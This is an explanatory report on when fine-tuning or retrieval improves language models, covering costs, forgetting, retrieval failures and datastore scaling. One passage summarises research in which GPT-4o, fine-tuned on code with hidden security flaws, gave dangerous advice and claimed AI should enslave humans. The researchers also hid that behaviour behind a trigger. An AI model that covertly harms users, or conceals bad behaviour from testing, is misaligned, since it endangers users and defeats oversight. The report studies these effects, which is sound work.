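Small models have a clearer advantage in cost than in quality. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sorting survey responses at Walmart into 16 categories. A RoBERTa model trained on the task reached an F1 score of 96 percent, against 83 percent for GPT-3.5 with prompting. RoBERTa processed 10,000 responses in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took six hours. Using the two together raised the score to 97.5 percent at 4.4 percent of the cost of GPT-3.5 alone, a reduction of about 23 times. GPT-3.5 is weak by 2026 standards, though, and a current model would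 probably come closer in quality.

The savings over current models can be modest. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a medical system built on a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Processing 10,000 cases costs $72, compared with $110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital that processes 10,000 cases a year would therefore save at most $56 a year, far less than the cost of preparing the training data. It might still prefer a model that runs on its own computers for privacy.

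Part of the saving also comes from using a smaller model, whether or not it is fine-tuned. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared GPT-5 with Gemma 4 26B, a freely downloadable model, on tasks that require software tools. Both completed about 60 percent of them. With no training for the task, Gemma cost $0.0022 per completed task on a desktop Mac, about a fifteenth of GPT-5's $0.0327. On a rented cloud processor it was only about three times cheaper. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a processor for small models, quotes an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning extends that saving to tasks the small model would otherwise do too poorly. A tenfold cost reduction is therefore realistic where a large model used to do a narrow job, but the fair comparison for fine-tuning is with the cheapest untuned model that does the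 job well enough.

OpenAI's customers had reported similar gains. In 2024 OpenAI described how the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its recommendations to job seekers. Indeed cut the length of its prompts by 80 percent, which helped it grow from fewer than a million messages a month to about 20 million. Quality rose by less when the Korean phone company SK Telecom had OpenAI fine-tune GPT-4 for customer service. The model became 33 percent more accurate at recognising what callers wanted, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5.

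### New facts, lost skills and changed behaviour

A company could train a model on the contents of its contracts instead of using a search system to look them up. The best-known experiment on this, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the model would learn the contents slowly and might get worse at recalling other facts.

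The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts and sampled many answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which happened for 36 percent of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the resulting models on other questions.

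Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the models had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm up to that point, but accuracy fell as the models went on to memorise them. After 50 passes over a training set of only unknown facts, accuracy on the full test fell from 37.5 to 25.8 percent. On questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

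A simple equation described most of the variation in test accuracy, in percent:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. The best training sets consisted of facts that the model got right with some prompts and wrong with others. These examples seem to have given it practice in recalling what it only half knew, which fits the view that fine-tuning mainly elicits what a model has already learned.

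A possible cause, discussed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to write the names in that fact even where they are irrelevant. Gekhman and colleagues largely avoided the damage by stopping training early or removing examples of facts the model didn't know, but either way the model never learns most of the new facts. Training on enough text can teach them, but OpenAI wrote that the customers who succeeded with fully custom models often had millions of examples or billions of tokens, which is far more than a few thousand contracts would provide.

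Fine-tuning can also weaken skills unrelated to its examples, a problem known as forgetting. Base models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on translation or summarisation usually damaged this ability, and more fine-tuning data often made it worse. LoRA preserved most of it. Fine-tuning sometimes improved translation from other languages into the language they had trained on, and again LoRA generally did better than full fine-tuning. Frankle and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a method that changes the model less also teaches it less. With LoRA, a developer can also remove the adapter to get the original model back.

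Fine-tuning can have a more alarming side effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI, yet the model's answers to ordinary questions on other subjects sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

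In another version of the training set, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the answers contained the same flaws. A model trained on this version did not show the broad change, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. A plausible explanation is that the original examples were typical of an assistant that harms its users without telling them, and that training made the model more like such an assistant in general. Betley and colleagues also made the bad behaviour appear only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so ordinary tests would miss it.

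So besides testing the model on a held-out set of lease questions, a developer needs the lawyers to check how it answers questions unrelated to leases. OpenAI tests customers' fine-tuned models for 13 categories of harmful content and blocks any model that fails too often in any category, but it recommends that customers also run their own tests.

### When general models catch up

Even a fine-tuned model with no side effects may not stay ahead for long. The standard example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. Bloomberg pretrained it from scratch on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat other open models of similar size on financial tasks.

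GPT-4 came out the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on several of the tasks Bloomberg had used. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76 percent, compared with 43 percent for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was better at picking out the names of people and organisations, but small models trained specifically for that task did better than either.

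This is good evidence that knowledge of a field does not make up for weaker general ability, at least on tasks that need reasoning. It is weaker evidence against fine-tuning, because Bloomberg trained a new model on a whole field, whereas fine-tuning usually teaches an existing model one task. The comparison also partly reflects the difference in budget, given what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Three years later, Christou and Tsoumakas found that small models trained on task-specific labels still outperformed GPT-5.4.

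OpenAI nevertheless decided that most of its customers no longer needed self-serve fine-tuning, though in April 2024 it had predicted that the vast majority of organisations would develop customised models. On 7 May 2026 it told developers that it was winding the service down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access that day. On 2 July, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer train new ones. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

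That public notice contains the dates but no reason. OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI similarly describes the model as following prompts literally and thoroughly.

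The explanation is plausible for many of the tasks customers had used the service for. A lawyer who wants every answer in the same fixed form can now ask for it. It is less convincing for tasks where the right answer depends on thousands of earlier decisions that nobody has written down as rules. The choice OpenAI offered was also uneven, since its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only three models from the GPT-4.1 family. Customers were comparing a fine-tuned older model with a newer one they could only prompt.

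They also could not keep their fine-tuned models indefinitely, because a fine-tuned model runs only as long as OpenAI offers its base model. The company set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The improvement has to be paid for again with every new base model, so it is worth less than it appears in a one-time comparison. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, argued that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with using the best general models with good context and tools.

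Some companies have drawn the opposite conclusion. According to Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, makers of AI coding tools such as Cursor and Cognition are training models more than ever, with their own machine-learning teams and processor clusters, and continuous reinforcement learning in their products. Voss said most other companies have stopped changing the model and work on the prompts, tools and tests around it. Those that still want to fine-tune can use LoRA on freely downloadable models, and in May 2026 Google and Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude as a service.

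## How retrieval works and where it fails

With retrieval, a model can answer questions about several thousand contracts without being trained on them, but a correct answer then depends on the search as well as the model.

### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks, "How much notice do we have to give to leave the Leeds warehouse?" A retrieval system does much of its work before anyone asks, including splitting every document into short passages, or chunks. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and their system used Wikipedia split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues tested current models in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), using 609 news articles split into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens.

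An embedding model computes an embedding for each chunk, a vector of several hundred to about 4,000 numbers, and another of the same length for the question when it arrives. The system scores a chunk $z$ against the question $x$ by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

$$s(x,z) = \sum_i q_i(x)\,v_i(z)$$

Embedding search can give a high score to a clause that lets the tenant "terminate on six months' notice" when the question is about leaving. Keyword search, for which BM25 is the standard method, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question. It can miss a clause that uses different words, but it easily finds a name like "Leeds". When Lewis and colleagues tried both, BM25 was slightly better for checking factual claims, which are full of names, and embeddings were much better for answering questions.

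Comparing the question with every chunk takes too long in a large collection, so an index groups similar vectors in advance. The system then searches only the groups closest to the question and may miss a good chunk in another group. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes an approximate index that can search 2 trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds.

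Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the best few dozen chunks and scores them again. An embedding model summarises each chunk before anyone asks a question, whereas a reranker can check whether the chunk answers the question asked. A reranker has to read the chunks again for every question, so it is usually too slow for a whole collection. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) describes an exception, a collection of fewer than 100 chunks, where a reranker consistently gave better results than embeddings.

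Finally, a program puts the best chunks into the prompt alongside the question, often with an instruction to answer only from those chunks and cite the source. Ten chunks of 256 tokens add 2,560 tokens to the prompt. If every step has worked, the model replies that the company must give six months' notice under clause 14.

### The original formula and today's practice

In the 2020 system, the language model read one chunk at a time. Lewis and colleagues calculated the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

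$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight of chunk $z$, which grows exponentially with the chunk's score. $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$ after reading that chunk. The sum covers only the highest-scoring chunks, five or ten of them during training.

Suppose the search returns the Leeds lease with a weight of 0.7 and a lease for another warehouse with a weight of 0.3. The model answers "six months" with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.1 after reading the second. The overall probability of that answer is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$.

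The formula also let researchers train the search and the language model together. Training on questions and correct answers raised the weight of chunks that made the correct answer more likely, so nobody had to label which chunks were relevant. Lewis and colleagues kept the chunks' vectors fixed and adjusted only the language model and the part that embeds questions.

Today's usual practice, as OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* describes it, is simpler. The system puts all the selected chunks into one prompt, and the model answers once:

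$$p(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

The model reads all the chunks at once instead of relying on a sum, so it can combine a lease with its amendment. Developers can pair an embedding model with a language model without training them together. A system called Fusion-in-Decoder had already replaced the sum with joined passages in 2021, according to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025). The scores now decide only which chunks enter the prompt and in what order, so the model has to detect when a chunk comes from the wrong lease.

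On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the 2020 system answered 44.5 percent correctly. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered without retrieval, got 34.5 percent. The retrieval system used a much smaller language model, with 400 million parameters, but the gain in accuracy was small, with about 15 percent fewer errors than T5.

The system was also easy to update. Lewis and colleagues asked it about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70 percent of the leaders correctly when given Wikipedia from the matching year, and at most 12 percent when given Wikipedia from the wrong year.

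### Retrieval inside the model

Around the same time, other researchers built retrieval more deeply into language models, and some of these systems matched models many times larger.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, made a datastore with one entry for every token in a corpus. Each entry contains the token and a vector for the text before it. To predict the next token, their kNN-LM finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them with the model's own prediction:

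$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

Without any further training, this lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 on a Wikipedia test. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a datastore of 3 billion, reached 13.73, while the same model trained on all 3 billion tokens without the datastore reached 15.17. But the benefit shrank in larger models. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports an improvement of 3.41 points for a GPT-2 model with 82 million parameters and 0.80 points for one with 774 million.

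*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) included the search in pretraining. The model learned to fill in missing names and dates using retrieved passages, and training raised a passage's score whenever it helped more than expected. With 330 million parameters, REALM answered 40.4 percent of Natural Questions correctly, more than T5, which was over 30 times larger. But each adjustment to the embedding model made the stored vectors slightly out of date, so the researchers recomputed about 13 million of them roughly every 500 training steps. When they did this 30 times less often, accuracy on their development questions fell from 38.2 to 28.7 percent.

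Borgeaud and colleagues' RETRO system retrieves passages for every 64 tokens of text and feeds them into extra layers of the network. With 7.5 billion parameters, it beat Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The researchers likened the gain from retrieval to making the model ten times as large. The gain stayed about constant for models between 150 million and 7 billion parameters.

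Part of RETRO's gain came from copying, because the datastore contained passages that overlapped with the test text. On the same Wikipedia test, perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval, 18.97 with Wikipedia as the datastore, and 3.92 with the full datastore. The researchers attribute the last result partly to such overlaps. RETRO was only slightly better than an ordinary model at predicting article summaries, where the input already contained everything the summary needed.

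In *Atlas* (2022), Izacard, Lewis and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model together with its search system. With only 64 training examples, the model answered 42.4 percent of Natural Questions correctly, almost three points more than Google's PaLM, which had about 50 times as many parameters. But it made only about 5 percent fewer errors than PaLM. On MMLU, Atlas matched or beat models with 15 times its parameters, a smaller advantage than on Natural Questions, which mostly tests factual memory.

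These ratios also leave out the datastore, and RETRO's largest index took up 93 terabytes. The ratios mix two effects as well, since retrieval can give a model new information or make text from its training easier to reach. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, says these effects need different controls. In the first kNN-LM experiment, the datastore was the training text itself, so none of the gain came from new information. A company's leases are new to the model, so the value of retrieving them depends less on how well the model remembers its training.

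### Missed passages and wrong answers

Retrieval can fail because the search misses the right passage, or because the model answers wrongly even with that passage in the prompt. Let $r$ be the recall, here the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage. If the model's accuracy is $a$ with the passage and $b$ without it, overall accuracy is

$$r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Suppose a model is right 30 percent of the time unaided and 95 percent of the time with the right passage. With 90 percent recall, its accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 88.5$ percent. Errors fall from 70 percent to 11.5, or about sixfold. A tenfold reduction takes about 97 percent recall:

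| Recall | Accuracy | Errors | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 3.9 times |
| 90% | 88.5% | 11.5% | 6.1 times |
| 95% | 91.8% | 8.3% | 8.5 times |
| 97% | 93.1% | 7.0% | about 10 times |
| 100% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 14 times |

If the model were right less than 93 percent of the time with the passage, even a perfect search could not reduce errors tenfold.

The calculation assumes that unaided accuracy is the same on the questions the search misses as on the rest. It may well be lower on the missed questions, since a search is less likely to find an obscure fact and a model is less likely to have learned it. On Natural Questions, the 2020 system answered only 11.8 percent of questions correctly when none of its retrieved passages contained the answer. If accuracy on the missed questions is 11.8 percent instead of 30 percent, 90 percent recall reduces errors 5.3-fold,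 and a tenfold reduction requires recall of nearly 98 percent.

Questions that need several passages are harder still. If a lease and its amendment each have an independent 90 percent chance of turning up, the search finds both only 81 percent of the time, and errors fall fourfold instead of sixfold. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with only 50 news questions, each needing two to four facts. The search found at least one of the relevant chunks far more reliably than all of them, and missing chunks limited the results more than the models' reading did. A model that can run further searches can look for the missing passage.

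Retrieval also misses passages because documents are split into chunks. The notice clause in a lease may refer only to "the Premises", while the Leeds address is on the first page. Once a program has cut the lease into chunks, nothing in the clause connects it to Leeds. Banerjee and colleagues found the same problem when questions identified a research paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Attaching the document's title to each chunk is an obvious remedy for the leases.

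### What embeddings cannot represent

A better embedding model cannot prevent every miss. Suppose that for every possible set of $k$ documents in a collection of $n$, there is some question for which exactly those documents should come first. Each set needs its own question vector, and those vectors must lie a certain distance apart, but only so many fit in a space with $d$ dimensions. From this, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a minimum for vectors of length 1:

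$$d \geq \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $2\gamma$ is the required gap in score between the relevant documents and the rest. For a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, all sets of two need at least 12 dimensions, all sets of 100 need 425, and all sets of 1,000 need 3,296. Web search engines typically use vectors with fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

Real systems need far more dimensions than the minimum. Weller and colleagues let a program place the vectors anywhere, without having to represent any language. It still needed about 18 dimensions, rather than the formula's 4, to separate all pairs of 100 documents.

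The researchers then wrote a simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents listing what a person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20 percent of the correct documents into their top 100. BM25 was almost perfect, since the questions and documents used the same words. When the researchers replaced the items with synonyms in a 46-document version, BM25's score fell by about 89 percent, below the scores of most of the embedding models.

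The number of dimensions explains only part of this. A program free to place the vectors anywhere could solve the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, but embedding models with thousands of dimensions could not. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that on realistic tests, too, embedding models often perform far worse than their document vectors would allow. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in learning where to place the question's vector.

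Some alternatives avoid the limit. Storing several vectors for each document gave much better results on LIMIT. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that, for some collections, a single vector per document must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above the others, while several vectors of manageable size are enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly with all 46 documents in its prompt.

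LIMIT is deliberately extreme, because it uses nearly every possible pair of 46 documents as the answer to some question. A question about one notice period needs only one clause, so the limit on embeddings should matter little. It is more likely to matter when a lawyer asks for every lease the company can end before 2028 without penalty, because those leases may have nothing else in common.

### Passages that mislead and passages a model ignores

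Even a relevant passage may not contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer follows from it. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had agreed with human labels 93 percent of the time, to classify the passages for questions from three standard tests. On one test, it classified the passages as insufficient for 55 percent of the questions.

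When models did not answer correctly despite having sufficient passages, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that they did not know. With insufficient passages, they were still right 35 to 62 percent of the time. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses or facts the models already knew, but in other cases an incomplete passage supplied information the model lacked. Recall counts a passage as either found or missed, so it does not measure this partial help.

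Retrieval also made the models less likely to decline a question. The share they declined fell from 84 to 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100 to 19 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of the extra answers were correct, but an employee who is confidently given the notice period from the wrong lease is worse off than one who gets no answer. Joren and colleagues tried training smaller models to answer "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. A separate check worked better. It considered both whether the passages contained enough information and how confident the model was, and it raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percent.

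Retrieving more chunks raises recall but also brings in more irrelevant text. RETRO improved with up to 40 retrieved passages and then began to get worse. In a test on correcting Icelandic sentences, OpenAI found that adding retrieved examples to a fine-tuned GPT-4 lowered its score by four points. The model had already learned the task from 1,000 examples, and more examples apparently added nothing useful.

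A model can also rely on what it learned in training, even when the prompt contradicts that. Banerjee and colleagues hid pairs of facts in long texts and asked models for an answer and the lines that supported it. When one of the facts conflicted with common knowledge, the models became much worse at giving a correct answer with the right evidence. The tests included recent models such as GPT-5.5, so the weakness is not limited to models from 2024. A model may therefore be more likely to get an unusual notice period wrong than a standard one, even with the clause in the prompt. Asking for citations at least makes the answer easier for the employee to check.

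### Long context windows as a substitute

In 2023 the mainstream GPT models could process only about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens at once, so a search system had to choose which text to put in the prompt. GPT-5.5 accepts up to 1.05 million tokens. A company that can fit all its documents in the prompt doesn't need to split them into chunks or rely on a search that could miss something.

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, tested GPT-5.4 mini and nano on 162 safety questions about three factory machines. They gave the models either passages from a search or the text of all three manuals. The full manuals raised average accuracy from 65.4 to 73.1 percent, cutting errors by about 22 percent, but cost 26 times as much per question. Nano, the smaller model, scored 70.4 percent with the full manuals, while mini scored 67.3 percent with embedding search. Even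 with the full manuals, more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. Some of those errors may come from diagrams and warning labels that were missing from the extracted text.

Accuracy can fall sharply as the prompt gets longer. On *CorpusQA* (2026), which asks for analysis across a whole collection of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 with 128,000 tokens and 50.7 with a million. Simple lookups are less affected. Earlier experiments found that models often missed information in the middle of a long prompt, but *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no such effect when Claude had to look up exact facts about drugs, even with 97.5 percent of its context window full. The two papers' results probably differ because finding one exact entry is easier than comparing hundreds of documents.

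Large document collections do not fit in a model's context window. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) notes that 10,000 documents of about 100 tokens each already come to a million tokens. A company with 3,000 contracts of 15,000 tokens each would need 45 million tokens, more than 40 times what GPT-5.5 accepts.

For the Leeds question, a sensible compromise is to search for the right lease and its amendments, then give the model those documents in full. The prompt might be 20,000 tokens long, about eight times the length of ten chunks. It would include both the address on the first page and the notice clause, but the search would still have to find every amendment.

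## How much retrieval is worth as models and datastores grow

RETRO's gain was comparable to making the model ten times as large. If that held for larger models and other kinds of question, retrieval alone would deliver the tenfold gain that Guo and Gil were asking about. Later experiments, with models up to about ten times the size of RETRO, mostly found smaller gains that depended heavily on the test.

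### Searching the training text again

A bigger model memorizes more of its training text, so it might gain less from retrieval. Fang and colleagues pretrained five models on about 20 tokens per parameter, then let each one search the collection its training text came from, about 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia, forum posts and mathematics. For each question, an embedding model found the 100 nearest documents and a reranker reordered them.

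The compute-equivalent gains below come from the MMLU curve given earlier. The last column shows the factor by which errors fell, calculated from the scores.

| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Compute-equivalent gain | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | $5.64\times10^{21}$ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 | 1.30 times |
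| 12.6 billion | $1.90\times10^{22}$ | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 | 1.30 times |
| 23.3 billion | $7.04\times10^{22}$ | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 | 1.30 times |
| 36.8 billion | $1.74\times10^{23}$ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 | 1.30 times |
| 77.8 billion | $7.34\times10^{23}$ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 | 1.30 times |

The average gain is 4.86. Retrieval raised the largest model's accuracy from 76.3 to 81.9 percent. On the curve, a model without retrieval would need $2.11\times10^{24}$ operations to reach that score, or 2.88 times the compute. But retrieval removed only about 23 percent of each model's errors, whatever its size.

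Scatter between training runs explains part of the fall in the compute-equivalent gain. The curve predicts 77.7 percent for the largest model without retrieval, more than it actually scored, so part of retrieval's benefit only brought the model back up to the curve. Measuring instead from the compute at which the curve reaches each model's actual score without retrieval gives gains of about 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 3.9. These still shrink with size, but most of the drop comes between the two smallest models. This method also removes the rise from 5.28 to 7.17, which Fang and colleagues took as a sign that retrieval works better with a better base model. Five training runs are too few to show how fast the gain shrinks.

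The researchers found 14.1 percent of the MMLU questions in their document collection, and 32 percent of those in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. When they dropped every document that shared 16 consecutive tokens with an MMLU question, the MMLU scores barely changed. A similar filter lowered the gain on MATH-500 but left a clear improvement.

The smaller models had also trained on only a fraction of the collection, so retrieval could have given them new information. To check this, Fang and colleagues limited the smallest model's search to the text it had trained on. It scored 58.6 percent, compared with 48.7 percent without retrieval and 60.6 percent with the whole collection. About 83 percent of the gain therefore came from text already in its training set, so pretraining evidently fails to capture a lot of the usable information in its data.

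The average gain from retrieval was 6.2 in science and mathematics but only 2.5 in the humanities. This difference is harder to explain, since one would expect retrieval to help most with facts. Technical knowledge may be harder to learn in pretraining, or the extra text may simply let the model do more computation.

### Adding retrieval and voting to an existing model

The same researchers also tried retrieval on Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model whose training data they did not control. The largest improvement came on SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts. The model answered 1.5 percent of the questions correctly without retrieval, 65.7 percent with it, and 74.0 percent when a reranker also sorted the documents. Retrieval with reranking therefore produced 49 times as many correct answers, but reduced errors only by a factor of 3.8.

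Much of this result depended on how well the datastore preserved Wikipedia, which contains over 70 percent of the answers. The model scored 55.4 percent with a standard copy from 2023 and 69.0 percent with a new copy, made with software that kept more of the tables and information boxes. Adding the other web pages that SimpleQA's makers had cited as sources raised the score to 85.2 percent, though a developer would not normally know which pages those were.

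The gains on MMLU were smaller, and Fang and colleagues added two techniques that use more computing per question. The first, voting, samples several answers and keeps the most common one. The second, variance reduction, chooses more varied documents and gives each attempt a different random selection of them.

| Method | MMLU | Compute-equivalent gain | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 71.6% | 1 | 1 |
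| Voting only | 75.3% | 2.10 | 1.15 times |
| Retrieval only | 76.6% | 2.78 | 1.21 times |
| Retrieval and reranker | 77.7% | 3.56 | 1.27 times |
| Retrieval, reranker and voting | 81.0% | 8.14 | 1.49 times |
| All of these and variance reduction | 82.1% | 11.10 | 1.59 times |

The full system exceeds a factor of ten, but retrieval alone contributes a factor of 2.78, or 3.56 with the reranker. The remaining factor of about 3.1 comes from answering the question repeatedly and varying the documents. The full system still makes more than half as many errors as the model alone. These figures assume that a curve fitted to one family of models applies to Llama, which had far more training text per parameter. Fang and colleagues think this assumption makes the figures too low.

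### What a larger datastore adds

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested whether retrieval keeps improving as the datastore grows. They assembled 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, and gave models the three best chunks for each question. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The Wikipedia column shows the better result from two copies of Wikipedia, which together make up about 2% of the full datastore.

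| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Full datastore | Reduction in errors, full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1% | 72.9% | 77.0% | 1.56 times |
| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 1.12 times |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6% | 38.5% | 39.4% | 1.05 times |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 1.07 times |

Wikipedia alone accounted for at least two thirds of the improvement on every test. It accounted for all of the improvement on Natural Questions, because that test's reference answers were taken from Wikipedia. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without retrieval on both factual tests. On MMLU and MedQA, no datastore was large enough for the smaller model to catch up.

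Perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew, with no sign of levelling off. As with RETRO, much of that improvement came from documents that shared wording with the test text. When Shao and colleagues filtered out such documents more strictly, the improvement shrank, but the Natural Questions results hardly changed.

Two years later, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, found that nearly all the benefit arrives early. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, with datastores of up to 20 tokens per parameter. The results on nine tests fitted this law:

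$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta} + L_0 - C\,N^{-\delta}\left(\frac{D}{10N}\right)^{-\zeta}\ln(1+\eta R)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of pretraining tokens and $R$ the number of datastore tokens, all in billions. $L$ is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The first three terms are an ordinary scaling law for pretraining, and the last is the gain from retrieval. Its factors $N^{-\delta}$ and $(D/10N)^{-\zeta}$ make up the interaction, letting the gain depend on the model's size and the number of pretraining tokens per parameter.

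On Natural Questions, $\delta$ is about 0.60 and $\zeta$ about 0.26. This means retrieval reduces $L$ by only a quarter as much in a model ten times as large with the same number of training tokens per parameter. Ten times as many training tokens per parameter cut that reduction by about 45 percent. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine tests. Including the interaction improved predictions modestly, lowering the average error on data left out of the fit from 7.0 to 6.3 percent.

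Singh and colleagues found that, in the median case, a datastore with one token per parameter gave 91 percent of the largest gain they observed. A model with 1 billion parameters would get most of the benefit from a datastore of 1 billion tokens and little more from 20 billion.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Shao and colleagues, because the datastore sizes in the two experiments hardly overlap. The smallest datastore in the 2024 experiments, a 1 percent sample, had about 14 billion tokens, close to the size of the largest one in the 2026 experiments. Under the fitted law, the gain also grows roughly with the logarithm of the datastore's size. Each tenfold expansion therefore adds about the same small amount, which is compatible with slow improvement up to a trillion tokens.

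*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found the same flattening with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers divided 264 million web documents into 12 equal parts and added one part at a time. The first part let the models answer 16 to 21 percent of the Natural Questions they had got wrong without retrieval, and the second added only 3 to 4 percentage points. After the fourth or fifth part, the improvements were hard to tell from chance. A larger collection helped because it was more likely to contain a passage with the answer, not because the models got better at using such passages.

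Choosing documents well can replace some of the growth in datastore size. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) filtered a web crawl from 894 billion words to 172 billion and added books, papers and educational text. With Llama 3.1 8B, their datastore beat the 1.4-trillion-token one on three of MMLU's four subject groups while using 4 percent as much memory.

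Singh and colleagues found that retrieving from text a model had already trained on gave 72 to 92 percent of the gain from retrieving from unseen text. The 83 percent in the experiment by Fang and colleagues falls within this range, though the measures differ. The extra benefit of unseen text was largest for models with little pretraining. But the unseen text came from the same web corpus as the training text and probably repeated many of the same facts.

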